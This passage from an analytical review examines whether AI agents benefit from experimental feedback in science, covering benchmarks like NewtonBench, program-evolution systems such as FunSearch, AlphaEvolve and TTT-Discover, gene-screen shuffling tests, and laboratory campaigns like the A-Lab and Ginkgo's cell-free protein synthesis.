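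Kabra and colleagues used NewtonBench to test a way of choosing experiments. Their framework, LLM-AutoSciLab, uses a small language model to propose many hypotheses and a larger one to pick a leading explanation, some alternatives and the regions worth searching. The program then runs the experiment for which the candidates' predictions differ most, and refits the candidates to all the data. It also refits the best candidate to random resamples of the data to check whether that candidate is stable. Once it is, the program uses further experiments to refine it.

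Disagreement between hypotheses is a good guide to which experiment to run. Suppose the rate of a reaction depends on the concentration *S* of its starting material. One hypothesis is that the rate is *S*/(1 + *S*), which levels off as *S* grows. Another is *S*/(1 + *S* + *S*²/100), in which too much of the material slows the reaction down. At *S* = 1 the formulas give 0.500 and 0.498, so a measurement with a 1% error could not distinguish them. At *S* = 100 they give 0.99 and 0.50, so a single rough measurement would be enough. An agent could collect many readings at low concentrations and still learn almost nothing about which formula is right.

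Kabra and colleagues report that LLM-AutoSciLab recovered up to 67.6% of the NewtonBench laws. They also built two benchmarks. In one, the agent controls seven conditions of an enzyme reaction without knowing which matter, and the framework recovered 35.1% of the 57 rate laws. In the other, the agent has to find which genes switch which others on or off, and the framework recovered 31.1% of the 45 networks exactly. When it chose experiments by disagreement, the framework needed a fifth to a half as many as the strongest competing methods.

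These results used small models, mainly GPT-4o mini, which was already old. The NewtonBench score is impressive because it about matches that of the much newer Muse-Glimmer in a plain loop. But LLM-AutoSciLab also used a separate program to fit formulas, so its results are not due to the language model alone. The simulated readings also contained no noise. In a real laboratory, noise could make the saving smaller, because readings would need repeating, or larger, because closely matched predictions would be impossible to tell apart.

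Yu and colleagues let the agent choose its experiments and audited how it used the results. Their scaffold, EpiCompass, keeps a tree of hypotheses. After each experiment, it replays the hypotheses on all the data so far and labels each result as supporting a hypothesis, conflicting with it or neutral. The language model then uses these labels to divide its belief among the hypotheses. To add a new hypothesis, it drafts four and selects one based on how well each fits the evidence and whether it opens a new direction. Before submitting an answer, it must review the whole tree and may then confirm the answer, change it or run more experiments.

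They compared this with the plain loop and two other methods under the same limits on experiments. Hypothesis Search also drafts four hypotheses and lets the model pick one, but keeps no tree. Popper runs experiments meant to refute the agent's hypothesis before the agent submits it. The table shows the percentage of NewtonBench laws recovered.

| Model | Plain loop | Hypothesis Search | Popper | EpiCompass |
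|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 46.6 | 49.9 | 53.7 | 60.9 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 37.7 | 40.3 | 44.2 | 53.0 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5 | 67.0 | 66.5 | 72.1 |

Since the models and the experiment limits were the same, the plain loop must have wasted some of its opportunities. Drafting more hypotheses recovers only a little of the loss. More computation alone doesn't explain EpiCompass's gain either, at least for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, where it used about half as many recorded tokens per task as Hypothesis Search.

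For that model, Yu and colleagues also classified the mistakes in 243 runs. The share in which the agent recognised conflicting evidence but kept its hypothesis fell from 15.7% in the plain loop to 9.5% with EpiCompass. Claims that the agent's own data did not support fell from 25.1% to 19.8%. Failures to explore widely enough fell only slightly, from 16.9% to 14.8%. Bookkeeping seems to help an agent follow its evidence more than it helps the agent come up with new ideas.

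Tracking beliefs doesn't always help, either. When Yu and colleagues removed the belief updates, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 82.4% on standalone laws but fell from 36.4% to 27.8% in complex systems. An agent studying a simple law may not need to keep track of rival explanations. On DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark of altered laws of motion with noisy observations, Gemini-3.7-Flash with EpiCompass passed 15.2% of worlds on the first attempt, the same as with Popper.

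*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) tests more directly whether seeing results improves a model's hypotheses. In its system, a language model proposes hypotheses and a numerical program fits and compares them. The researchers showed the language model the current beliefs about the hypotheses, diagnostic information, both or neither. On two benchmarks, the final prediction error was lowest with both and highest with neither. The numerical program had all the data in every version, so the benefit came from what the language model saw. This may have helped partly by leading to better experiments, because each version chose its own experiments.

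### When prior knowledge does most of the work

Invented worlds leave out much of science. The true answer is always of a kind the designers could program, so nobody has to conceive of a new kind of explanation or build an instrument to look for it. Experiments are quick and return readings in the expected form. In Openhagen Worlds the agent also knows the exact rule for success, whereas a chemist may have to decide what counts as success. A high score is therefore evidence of skill within a defined problem, and nobody has yet shown how well it predicts performance in a laboratory.

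The designers also remove the knowledge a model would normally bring. This makes the tests clean, but they cannot show how much the loop adds when the model already knows a lot about the subject. To measure that, researchers can replay real experiments. The agent chooses what to test, and a program looks up the result in the measurements from a finished study.

The strongest evidence against the value of feedback comes from such a replay. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) used five datasets in which biologists had disrupted more than 18,000 genes, one per cell, and measured the effect. In each of five rounds, the agent picked 128 genes and then read the results, trying to find the several hundred "hits" with a strong effect. In a control condition, Gupta and colleagues shuffled the results among the genes, so that the agent might read one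 gene's measurement under another gene's name. The overall numbers stayed the same but no longer indicated which genes mattered.

Shuffling the results made no difference. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet found a total of about 265 hits across the five datasets with true results and 270 with shuffled ones, averaged over five runs. Choosing genes at random found about 152. Claude's knowledge of biology evidently helped a lot, but it gained nothing from its experiments, so in practice it behaved like a single-pass system with 640 guesses. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B, also did no worse with shuffled results. The agent came from *BioDiscoveryAgent* (2024), where an earlier version of Claude had appeared to use both its knowledge and its observations.

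The true results did contain something to learn. Linear UCB, a standard statistical method that updates after every round, found 421 hits over the same datasets. It worked from numerical descriptions of the genes, which make it easier to spot untested genes that resemble promising ones. The language model had no such tool in the shuffling test.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that current language models do not design experiments from feedback in practice. But the shuffling test covered only those three models, the strongest of which dates from 2024. They used Claude 4 Sonnet elsewhere in the paper but not in this test, so their result is weak evidence about newer models.

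Later work suggests that newer models do use feedback. *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) ran 800 replicated experiments on data from Cell Painting, a method that photographs stained cells to show how a treatment has changed them. An agent that updated its hypotheses from the results made 53.4% more discoveries than one that relied only on what the model had learned in training.

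In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in gene screens like those of Gupta and colleagues. They used 20 screens from after 2021 and let each model choose 100 genes in each of ten rounds. In the comparison condition, the model saw which genes it had already chosen but not whether they were hits. This is close to a comparison with best-of-N, since both versions can test the same number of genes. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 24.6% of all hits with the results and 22.9% without. GLM-5.1, an open model, found 21.0% with them and 19.1% without. Every model did better with the results, but most of the performance remained without them.

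The way Edwards and colleagues removed the feedback also matters. Hiding the results leaves a model to rely on its prior knowledge, whereas shuffled results could mislead a model that trusted them. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been making serious use of its results, shuffling them should have hurt it more than hiding them would. That makes the older result harder to dismiss and the improvement since then more likely to be real. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the gene screens and the Cell Painting experiments differ in both task and models.

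A shuffling test from October 2026 does little to settle whether agents benefit from experimental feedback. *FGSS-BO* (2026) describes an optimiser in which a language model manages hypotheses. In a task on retinal cells grown from stem cells, the researchers shuffled the results sent to the hypothesis manager but left them intact for other parts of the system. The final score was 0.0275 higher with true results, but the 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.085, and the shuffled version made faster early progress. With only six pairs of runs, and most of the system still receiving correct data, the test could easily have missed a real benefit.

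In the gene screens, at least, the language models did not learn all they could have from the results. Edwards and colleagues trained a small neural network on 1,349 earlier screens to choose genes based on results. It started more slowly than Gemini, which knew more biology, but kept improving while Gemini levelled off. When Gemini chose the genes for the first three rounds and the network chose them for the other seven, together they found 27.7% of the hits, compared with 24.6% for Gemini alone.

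## Discovery by computation: feedback against repeated independent attempts

In the gene screens, a model had only enough experiments to test a small share of the genes. In much of mathematics and programming, a computer can score a candidate answer within minutes, so a developer can test thousands of candidates. This makes best-of-N, which generates independent answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, a serious alternative to iteration.

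### What a partial score is worth

Suppose an answer has four parts that must all be right, and each guess at a part has a 1 in 10 chance of being right. Someone who can submit only whole answers needs 10,000 tries on average. Someone who can check each part separately needs about 10 tries per part, or 40 in all. Forty independent guesses at the whole answer would have only a 0.4% chance of including the right one, though the best of them would usually have at least two parts right.

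The guesser can still finish in about 40 tries if the check gives only the number of correct parts, without identifying the faulty ones. The guesser changes one part at a time and keeps any change that raises the score. But if the check shows only whether the whole answer is right, the advantage disappears, because a failure gives no hint about what to change. Remembering past failures only lets the guesser avoid repeating them.

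The saving also depends on how good the guesser is. If each part has a 1 in 2 chance of being right, guessing the whole answer at once takes 16 tries on average, and checking part by part takes 8. If each part has a 9 in 10 chance, one or two guesses at the whole answer are usually enough. A better model may therefore not need feedback on a task where a weaker one does.

In real problems the parts also interact. A change that helps only in combination with another may lower the score on its own, and a search that keeps only improvements will discard it. Independent attempts can't get stuck this way, since each one starts afresh. Whether feedback works better than independent attempts therefore has to be measured for each problem.

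### Evolving programs with a language model

FunSearch was an early system of this kind. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied it to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a grid with no three in a line. Each point is a list of 0s, 1s and 2s, and lines wrap around at the edges. FunSearch prompts a language model to write a program that generates the points, rather than to list the points directly.

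The researchers write a fixed program that adds points in order of priority and skips any that would complete a line. Only the short function that sets the priorities can change, and it initially gives every point the same priority. In each round, FunSearch takes two earlier versions of this function from a database, favouring high scorers, and puts them in a prompt with the better one last. The language model then writes a new version. An evaluator runs it, scores it by the size of the resulting set, and stores it with its score, unless it fails to run or breaks the rules. The database is divided into separate populations called islands. Every four hours, FunSearch clears the lower-scoring half of the islands and restarts each from one of the best programs on a surviving island, so that the search does not get stuck at a local optimum.

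FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before, though only in 4 of 140 runs. The scaffold around the model did most of the iterating. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe the model made little use of the problem's context and mainly supplied varied programs, some with interesting ideas.

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* also reports a search without evolution, in which the model received the same initial prompt every time and the researchers kept the best program (best-of-N). The test problem, a relative of the cap set problem, has a full solution of 3,003 points. FunSearch found a full solution in two of five runs, generating roughly two million programs, while the version without evolution never found one. A difference of two runs could be luck, but the best sets were also smaller on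 average without evolution.

FunSearch could not solve this problem at first, even with evolution. It succeeded only after the researchers read one of its programs for a smaller case, noticed that the solution was symmetric, and restricted the search to symmetric sets, so people carried out this part of the iteration.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the system it is named after as a substantial enhancement of FunSearch. The system can change whole files of code and needs thousands of samples rather than millions. A user supplies a scoring function and a starting program with the changeable parts marked. The scaffold picks a parent program from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with other earlier programs and their scores. The language model proposes edits to the parent. The scaffold applies them, runs the new program, usually on easy tests before hard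 ones, and adds it to the database with its scores.

One task was to multiply small matrices using fewer multiplications. For two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48, one fewer than the method known since 1969. It found this method by making 15 successive edits to a standard search program. Novikov and colleagues also tested it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% and improved on it for about 20%.

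AlphaEvolve was also tested without evolution, with the model given the same starting program every time. The test used the matrix problem and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. On both, this version did worse on average over three runs than the full system with the same computing budget. Removing the background information from the prompt also hurt results on both tasks, so AlphaEvolve's results are not due to feedback alone.

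### Updating the model while it works on one problem

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve change the prompt but not the model. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduced TTT-Discover, which also updates the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, using reinforcement learning on a single problem. The aim is one excellent answer to that problem, whether or not the model gets better at anything else.

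Each run has 50 steps. At each step the system picks eight starting solutions, mostly from its own earlier attempts, and the model makes 64 attempts to improve on each. A program scores all 512 attempts, and the system updates the model's weights. A full run totals 25,600 attempts and costs around $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which suits a model that will be used many times but is less suited to discovery. If the fastest known program takes 2,000 microseconds, one that takes 1,900 is a new record but earns nearly the same reward. TTT-Discover instead raises log E[e^(β*R*)], where *R* is the reward, E is the average over attempts, and β sets how strongly the best attempts dominate. With β = 10, an attempt whose reward is 0.5 higher counts about 150 times as much (e⁵ ≈ 148). TTT-Discover likewise favours starting solutions whose best descendant scored well,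 with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared this with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b. The table shows results on seven tasks, with the best earlier result by a person or an AI system.

| Task | Best earlier result | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
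| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Graphics-chip program, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Programming contest, geometry (higher) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Programming contest, scheduling (higher) | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

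TTT-Discover beat best-of-N on all seven, but by very different margins. The gap was largest for the graphics-chip program, where the best independent attempt took more than four times as long to run. The winning program merged small operations to reduce memory traffic, lowered the numerical precision, and passed the heaviest multiplication to a standard library. If each of these changes brings a measurable speed-up, the task resembles the four-part answer with a partial score, which would help explain why feedback helps so much.

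Erdős's problem is the most favourable to independent attempts. It asks for a way to split the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two equal sets so that no difference between a number in one set and a number in the other occurs too often. The score is an upper bound on the lowest possible count of the most common difference, as a fraction of *n*. Best-of-N beat AlphaEvolve's bound, so a single-pass system made a small but real discovery. However, each attempt was a program that could run for up to ten minutes, and most of these programs were optimisation algorithms that improved their own solutions step by step, using feedback that was never passed to the model.

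A further experiment on the graphics-chip task separated the two kinds of feedback, with the same number of attempts in each version.

| Builds on earlier solutions | Updates the weights | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1,203 |
| Yes | No | 2,061 |
| No | Yes | 5,274 |
| No | No | 5,352 |

Most of the speedup came from building on earlier solutions. Updating the weights alone barely reduced the time, but it cut the time by another 42% when the model could also build on earlier solutions. These are the best results from individual runs, so small differences between versions mean little, but luck is unlikely to explain the gap between 2,000 and 5,000 microseconds.

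In the code-writing experiments in *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), results peaked after one or two steps of this kind of training and then got worse. The paper attributes the difference to how much information the rewards carry, arguing that tasks with frequent, graded rewards quickly stop benefiting from more training. But its experiments also had no store of earlier solutions to build on and used 320 attempts instead of 25,600. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' own results suggest that the missing store may be the better explanation.

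The same paper criticises TTT-Discover for matching best-of-N on the number of attempts rather than on total computation. Updating the weights takes extra computation, so a fair budget would allow best-of-N more than 25,600 attempts. That could change the ranking where the margin is small. Independent sampling would probably still lose on the graphics-chip task, where even the version without weight updates was more than twice as fast.

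### How well simple methods do

A feedback loop that beats independent attempts on some tasks may not need to be elaborate. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. The first, independent sampling, is best-of-N. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, asks the model for a batch of programs, shows it a random selection of those that ran successfully, without favouring high scorers, and then asks for another batch, repeating this for a few rounds.

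Gideoni and colleagues gave each method $20 per problem on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and sequential sampling did so on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because the runs were expensive. They also tested the methods on ten tasks of designing algorithms for hard optimisation problems, with 50 programs per method, and both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. They suggest that one reason may be that ShinkaEvolve works strictly in sequence and can follow an unpromising path for too long.

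These results are stronger evidence against complex evolutionary methods than against feedback. Sequential sampling also uses feedback, because the model sees programs that passed a test, so comparing it with independent sampling is the more useful test of iteration. On the nine mathematical problems, sequential sampling did better on four, independent sampling did better on two, and they tied on three. In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling did better in seven and independent sampling in three. Feedback seems to help somewhat, but not on every problem.

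Both methods had small budgets in these tests, but Gideoni and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold at larger ones. The TTT-Discover experiments provide a partial check, because they also included OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, with 25,600 attempts on four of the tasks. OpenEvolve did better than best-of-N on both autocorrelation inequalities and on the single-cell data, but worse on Erdős's problem. Its prompts grew so long that many of its answers were cut short, so it might otherwise have done better.

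How people set up a problem can matter more than either kind of search. AlphaEvolve had improved a bound in an uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods reached the same value. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a wider class of functions and make it easier to optimise. All three methods now reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. Expert advice in the prompt can also help. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve reached the best bound in three of three runs with such advice and in one of three without it. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and likewise found that a good formulation, or a mention of the right theorem, could decide whether it made progress.

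Feedback can also mislead when scores are noisy. In another test, the methods designed scaffolds for answering questions from a mathematics competition, and each score came from about a hundred answers. All the automated methods picked scaffolds whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on new questions. A search that tests many candidates this way tends to pick a lucky one. When Gideoni and colleagues measured the chosen scaffolds more carefully, ShinkaEvolve's was no better than the one from independent sampling, and a simple majority vote over several answers did better than both. Evolutionary search has an additional problem, because it may build its next candidates on the lucky ones.

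### Retraining a predictor between rounds

Feedback can also improve the program that decides which candidates to test. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a system that searches for crystals that should be stable. Cubuk worked on it before founding Periodic Labs. GNoME is a graph neural network, not a language model. It treats a crystal as atoms joined by links and predicts the crystal's energy. According to 机器之心, Fedus and Cubuk discussed GNoME's lack of a language model and agreed that the two approaches belonged together.

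Each round begins with a large number of candidates, many of them made by swapping elements in known crystals. The network discards those it predicts to be unstable. A simulation based on density functional theory computes the energy of the rest, and the results, including the network's mistakes, become training data for the next round. The hit rate is the share of simulated candidates that are stable compared with previously known materials. Over six rounds, it rose from under 6% to over 80% when the network was given the arrangement of the atoms, and from under 3% to 33% when it was given only the chemical formula. Finding a stable candidate takes about 17 simulations at a hit rate of 6% and slightly more than one at 80%.

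This is a very large improvement, but it does not show how much choosing candidates based on earlier results helped, because each round also added training data. To separate the two effects, one would run the same total number of simulations on candidates chosen all at once, train the network once, and compare hit rates. Merchant and colleagues attribute the rise to scale, consistent with their finding that errors fell as a power law as data increased. GNoME is therefore good evidence that simulation can supply useful training data, but weaker evidence that adaptive design helps.

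The hits are also predictions. The search added 381,000 entries to the final list of stable crystals, and experimenters had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

### Mathematical proofs and single-pass discovery

Romera-Paredes and colleagues placed theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because a proof is either complete or not, and they saw no clear way to give partial credit. A model that could only guess whole proofs and learn whether they were right would be like the guesser who needs 10,000 tries. But mathematicians can check one step of an argument by thinking about it before the rest exists, and so can a capable model. It can therefore work part by part within a single pass, without outside evidence. Its checks may be wrong, so a final check in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, is very useful.

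In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts covering 17 fields, some with Lean proofs. 机器之心 reports that one unreleased model produced them, using on average about as much computing per result as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking mode. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes earlier results, including new bounds on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions. The text the model generated to find all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote Lean proofs afterwards.

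These results seem to belong with long reasoning, the third of the five grades of system, which would make them single-pass discoveries. They count strongly against the claim that discovery needs iteration with outside evidence, at least in mathematics. They are also more than small improvements to known bounds. Another OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points can be exactly one unit apart, and one of the mathematicians OpenAI quotes called the solution "an outstanding achievement".

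Two details could weaken this conclusion. If the model ran programs while it worked, for example to test small cases, some of the results should count as iteration against computation. Three hours per result is short if most attempts succeeded, but if that figure leaves out many failures, the process looks more like best-of-N across problems.

The Navier–Stokes result took far more work and is harder to classify. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents took some 88 hours to find a proof that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. They sent 2.7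 million messages, about 270 each, and wrote some 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

OpenAI's researchers steered the agents as results came in. They had set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and several easier ones. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. The researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and switched them to a newer version of the model when it became available. They also had a program collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes OpenAI's mathematicians as directing the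 agents.

Some of the direction came from outside OpenAI, which began the effort after hearing a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had proved a blow-up for the Euler equations with an outside force. Credit for the Navier–Stokes result is in dispute, and OpenAI denies having seen Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before they released it. Scientific American traces the idea of using the outside force to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Most experts had assumed that the force made no difference.

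The Navier–Stokes system was not best-of-N, because the agents built on one another's work. Since they could run code, it fits best under iteration against computation. But OpenAI does not report how much the code contributed. The Lean check, which took another 17 hours, came after the agents had found the proof, and messages between agents are not outside evidence. If the agents relied mainly on reasoning and published mathematics, the effort was closer to a single pass of long reasoning spread over thousands of agents, with people adjusting its course. This single success also had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether 10,000 agents working independently for the same time would have found the proof.

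## Laboratory campaigns: what the first round found and what later rounds added

Laboratory experiments are slow and expensive, and researchers who connect a model to a laboratory usually devote all their experiments to getting the best result they can. None of the published accounts of the campaigns below describes a comparison arm in which the same system proposed as many experiments without seeing any results. But most of the campaigns ran in rounds, and in the first round the agent has no results to learn from. An iterating agent therefore starts as a single-pass system, and usually as best-of-N, since the laboratory tests many proposals at once. Comparing the first round with later ones gives some idea of what feedback added, as long as one keeps track of everything else that changed in between.

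### Published recipes, and what the failures added

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, used one method for its first recipes and another for its later ones, so the contribution of each method is easy to identify. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it 57 compounds to make, all of which calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly stable. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the products by X-ray diffraction. The laboratory tested 353 recipes over 17 days.

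Models trained on 33,343 procedures from the literature proposed the first recipes. They mostly found known materials similar to the target and reused their starting powders, much as a chemist would begin. Each target had up to five recipes, all at one temperature so that they could share a furnace. If none gave a yield above 50%, ARROWS³, the algorithm that found the route to the sodium–tellurium–molybdenum oxide, chose further experiments based on the results.

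The A-Lab made 36 of the 57 compounds, 30 of them with the first recipes, which came from the literature. ARROWS³ raised the yield of nine compounds, including six that the first recipes had not produced at all. Feedback therefore accounts for one in six of the successes. This fraction understates the algorithm's effectiveness, because ARROWS³ was used only on compounds that the first recipes could not make well. It succeeded with six of the 23 compounds for which those recipes had clearly failed, or about a quarter.

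ARROWS³ assumes that powders react two at a time. It recorded 88 such reactions during the campaign and skipped any recipe that would only lead back to intermediates already observed. This shrank some searches by up to 80%. For the phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉, an early route formed two intermediates that left only 8 meV per atom to drive the last step. A different set of powders formed another intermediate, which left 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%. The new recipe avoided the reactions that had blocked the old one, so this gain is unlikely to be just luck.

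The researchers could also do things that the algorithm, ARROWS³, could not. Eleven of the 17 remaining failures involved slow reactions, for which a standard remedy is to grind the product again and heat it to a higher temperature. When the researchers did this by hand, they obtained two more compounds. Other failures in the A-Lab led them to doubt the calculations that had selected the targets. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead, a well-known compound that the calculations rate as highly unstable. If that rating is wrong, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ is probably not stable after all.

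The original version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the products and concluded that none was a new material. They argued that automated analysis of the diffraction patterns used to identify the products was not yet reliable, and that the predictions ignored disorder. A calculation gives each element its own positions in the crystal, but in a real sample two elements often share positions at random, and the disordered version may already be known.

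In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They re-analysed the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. They also dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. In the corrected article, they acknowledge earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets and count a partly disordered version of a target as a success.

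Given this dispute, the claim to have discovered dozens of materials no longer holds. The comparison between first and later recipes is still mostly valid, because the programs that proposed the recipes had not seen the earlier reports and both kinds of recipe were judged by the same test. But the dispute exposes a weakness of closed loops. ARROWS³ chose its next experiment from the automated reading of the last one, and four of the 40 successes turned out to be uncertain. A misread pattern is persistent noise, so repeating the measurement would probably not correct it.

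### When people change the experiment as well

OpenAI expects much more from later rounds. "In much of life science, the bottleneck is iteration", it wrote in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), announcing a campaign with Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with an automated laboratory in Boston. Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins outside living cells. A chemist breaks open bacteria and mixes the extract with DNA for the desired protein, salts, energy sources and building blocks. The proportions matter a lot, and there are too many combinations to test them all. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 design mixtures to make a fluorescent test protein as cheaply as possible.

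GPT-5 designed the first batch from memory, without example recipes or earlier results. Robots ran each batch on plates with 384 small wells. The model then analysed the results in a laboratory notebook and designed the next batch. The table shows the six steps of the campaign and what changed at each one besides the new results.

| Step | Plates | Distinct mixtures | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
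| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Staff adjusted stock solutions to make measurements more consistent |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | None described |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Additional ingredients, from GPT-5's suggestions |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | New DNA template, better cell extract, more detailed data, internet access, a computer, analysis software, and a preprint with the best existing recipe |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | None described |
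| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Designs selected with a scoring guide written by experts |

The lowest cost per gram of protein fell at every step. Step 1 produced cheaper mixtures that made about as much protein as before, and Step 2 improved both cost and yield. In Step 3, many mixtures did better than the best published recipe had in the same kind of plates. The final recipe, retested in larger tubes, cost $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the published one, and made 27% more protein per litre.

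Ginkgo's staff made most of the other changes, though some followed the model's advice. GPT-5 had suggested so many extra ingredients in its notebook that the researchers asked it to rank them, then bought those they could. Several, including ribose, potassium phosphate and nucleoside monophosphates (cheaper forms of the building blocks of RNA), were important in the published recipe, which GPT-5 had not yet seen, so the model clearly had useful ideas of its own. But the largest jump came at Step 3, when the published recipe, new tools and better biological materials were introduced together. Smith and colleagues attribute the jump to the combination, and nobody can tell from these data how much each change contributed.

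It is also unclear how much of the 40% reduction in cost per gram came from GPT-5's choices. Higher yield accounts for roughly half of the reduction, and the rest comes from a mixture that costs about 23% less per litre. Cell extract and DNA made up over 90% of the cost of the published recipe, so the mixture would have been less than 10% cheaper even if the other ingredients had been free. Most of the saving per litre must therefore come from using less extract and DNA. Ginkgo's standard protocol fixed the amounts of both, with 25% extract instead of 30% and a little over half as much DNA, and GPT-5 chose the other ingredients. The model still deserves credit if its mixtures produced more protein from less extract, but the improved preparation of the extract may also have helped. The comparison uses published figures for the older recipe. Running that recipe with Ginkgo's own extract and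 DNA would have shown how much of the gain was due to the mixture.

GPT-5 also drew general conclusions from the data, with some human guidance, including that spermidine, a cheap additive, increases the yield. In Step 5, mixtures with spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. Some or all of this difference may have other causes, because GPT-5 chose which mixtures received spermidine and may have added it mainly to those that were better for other reasons. Adding it to a random half of the mixtures would have shown how much it increased the yield. The cheapest final recipe contains no spermidine. Smith and colleagues call GPT-5's conclusions plausible but say that they need further experiments.

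### Ideas that came before the experiments

In the A-Lab and at Ginkgo, the later rounds at least improved the main result. In another OpenAI campaign, the main idea came before the laboratory ran any experiments. *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how GPT-5.4 worked with Maria, an automated chemistry system built by Molecule.one, to improve Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that joins carbon to nitrogen and is useful for making drugs. The reaction gives poor yields with primary sulfonamides, a family of molecules common in medicines. GPT-5.4 identified this weakness itself and suggested adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO.

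In the first round, Maria tested ten oxidants, and TEMPO stood out. After analysing the data, the system proposed a narrower second round, in which a much cheaper relative, 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, worked almost as well. The two rounds together took 10,080 small reactions. Under the best conditions, the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions with yields above 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Chemists then repeated 14 of the reactions by hand on a larger scale and saw an improvement in 11. R&D World notes that these hand-run tests included reactions with no oxidant. Those reactions are a proper control for the effect of TEMPO, but they don't show whether the system could have found the cheaper substitute without its first-round results.

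A larger first round might have found the substitute too, but to be sure of including it, the chemists would have had to test cheaper relatives of all ten oxidants, when only those of TEMPO turned out to matter. Adaptive design ordinarily has this advantage, and here it saved money on a discovery already made. The first round also depended on people. The system generated and ranked thousands of proposals using prompts that scientists had written, and chemists chose four of the highest-ranked ones to test. They also corrected some of the plans, for example ruling out a solvent that might have reacted with the stronger oxidants. Experiments supported three of the four proposals and disproved the other, so most of the selected ideas were good before any feedback. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports a newer campaign in which Gemini 4 and Maria conceived and validated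 a new one-pot reaction in 31 days.

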